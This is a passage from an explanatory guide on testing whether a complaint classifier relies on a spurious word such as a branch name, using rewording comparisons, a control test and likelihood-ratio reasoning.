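3. **Compare texts with equal output scores.** Of 30 other rewordings, 12 have almost the same logits as the original, and "Leeds" comes first in seven of those. A drop in confidence therefore doesn't account for the change.
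4. **Turn the suspected reason into a behavioural test.** The tester adds "Leeds" to 200 complaints that aren't urgent, and the classifier now flags 46 of them. As a control, the tester adds "York" to the same 200, and it flags three.
5. **Decide for the use in question.** The classifier treats a branch name as a sign of urgency, so the developers should retrain it before anyone relies on it for complaints that mention Leeds.

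Step 4 should carry the most weight, because a good behavioural test separates faulty models from sound ones much better than instability does. If the test flags 60% of shortcut models (missing the rest because it targets the wrong word) and 2% of sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 30.

| Chance of a shortcut before the test | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 80% | 5% |
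| 40% | 95% | 21% |

Even a weak warning is serious if the model then fails the test. When the model passes after a strong warning, there is still about a one in five chance that the warning is correct, so the tester should try other suspicious words before clearing the model.

If the model passes every behavioural test but its explanations keep changing, the company can still use the labels to sort complaints, provided it checks them against fresh samples. It shouldn't tell a customer that "late" or "Leeds" was the reason for a decision until it has established which one the model used. If it regularly has to give people reasons and can't establish them, it may do better with a simpler model, such as the scorecards lenders have long used, where the points show what counted against the applicant.
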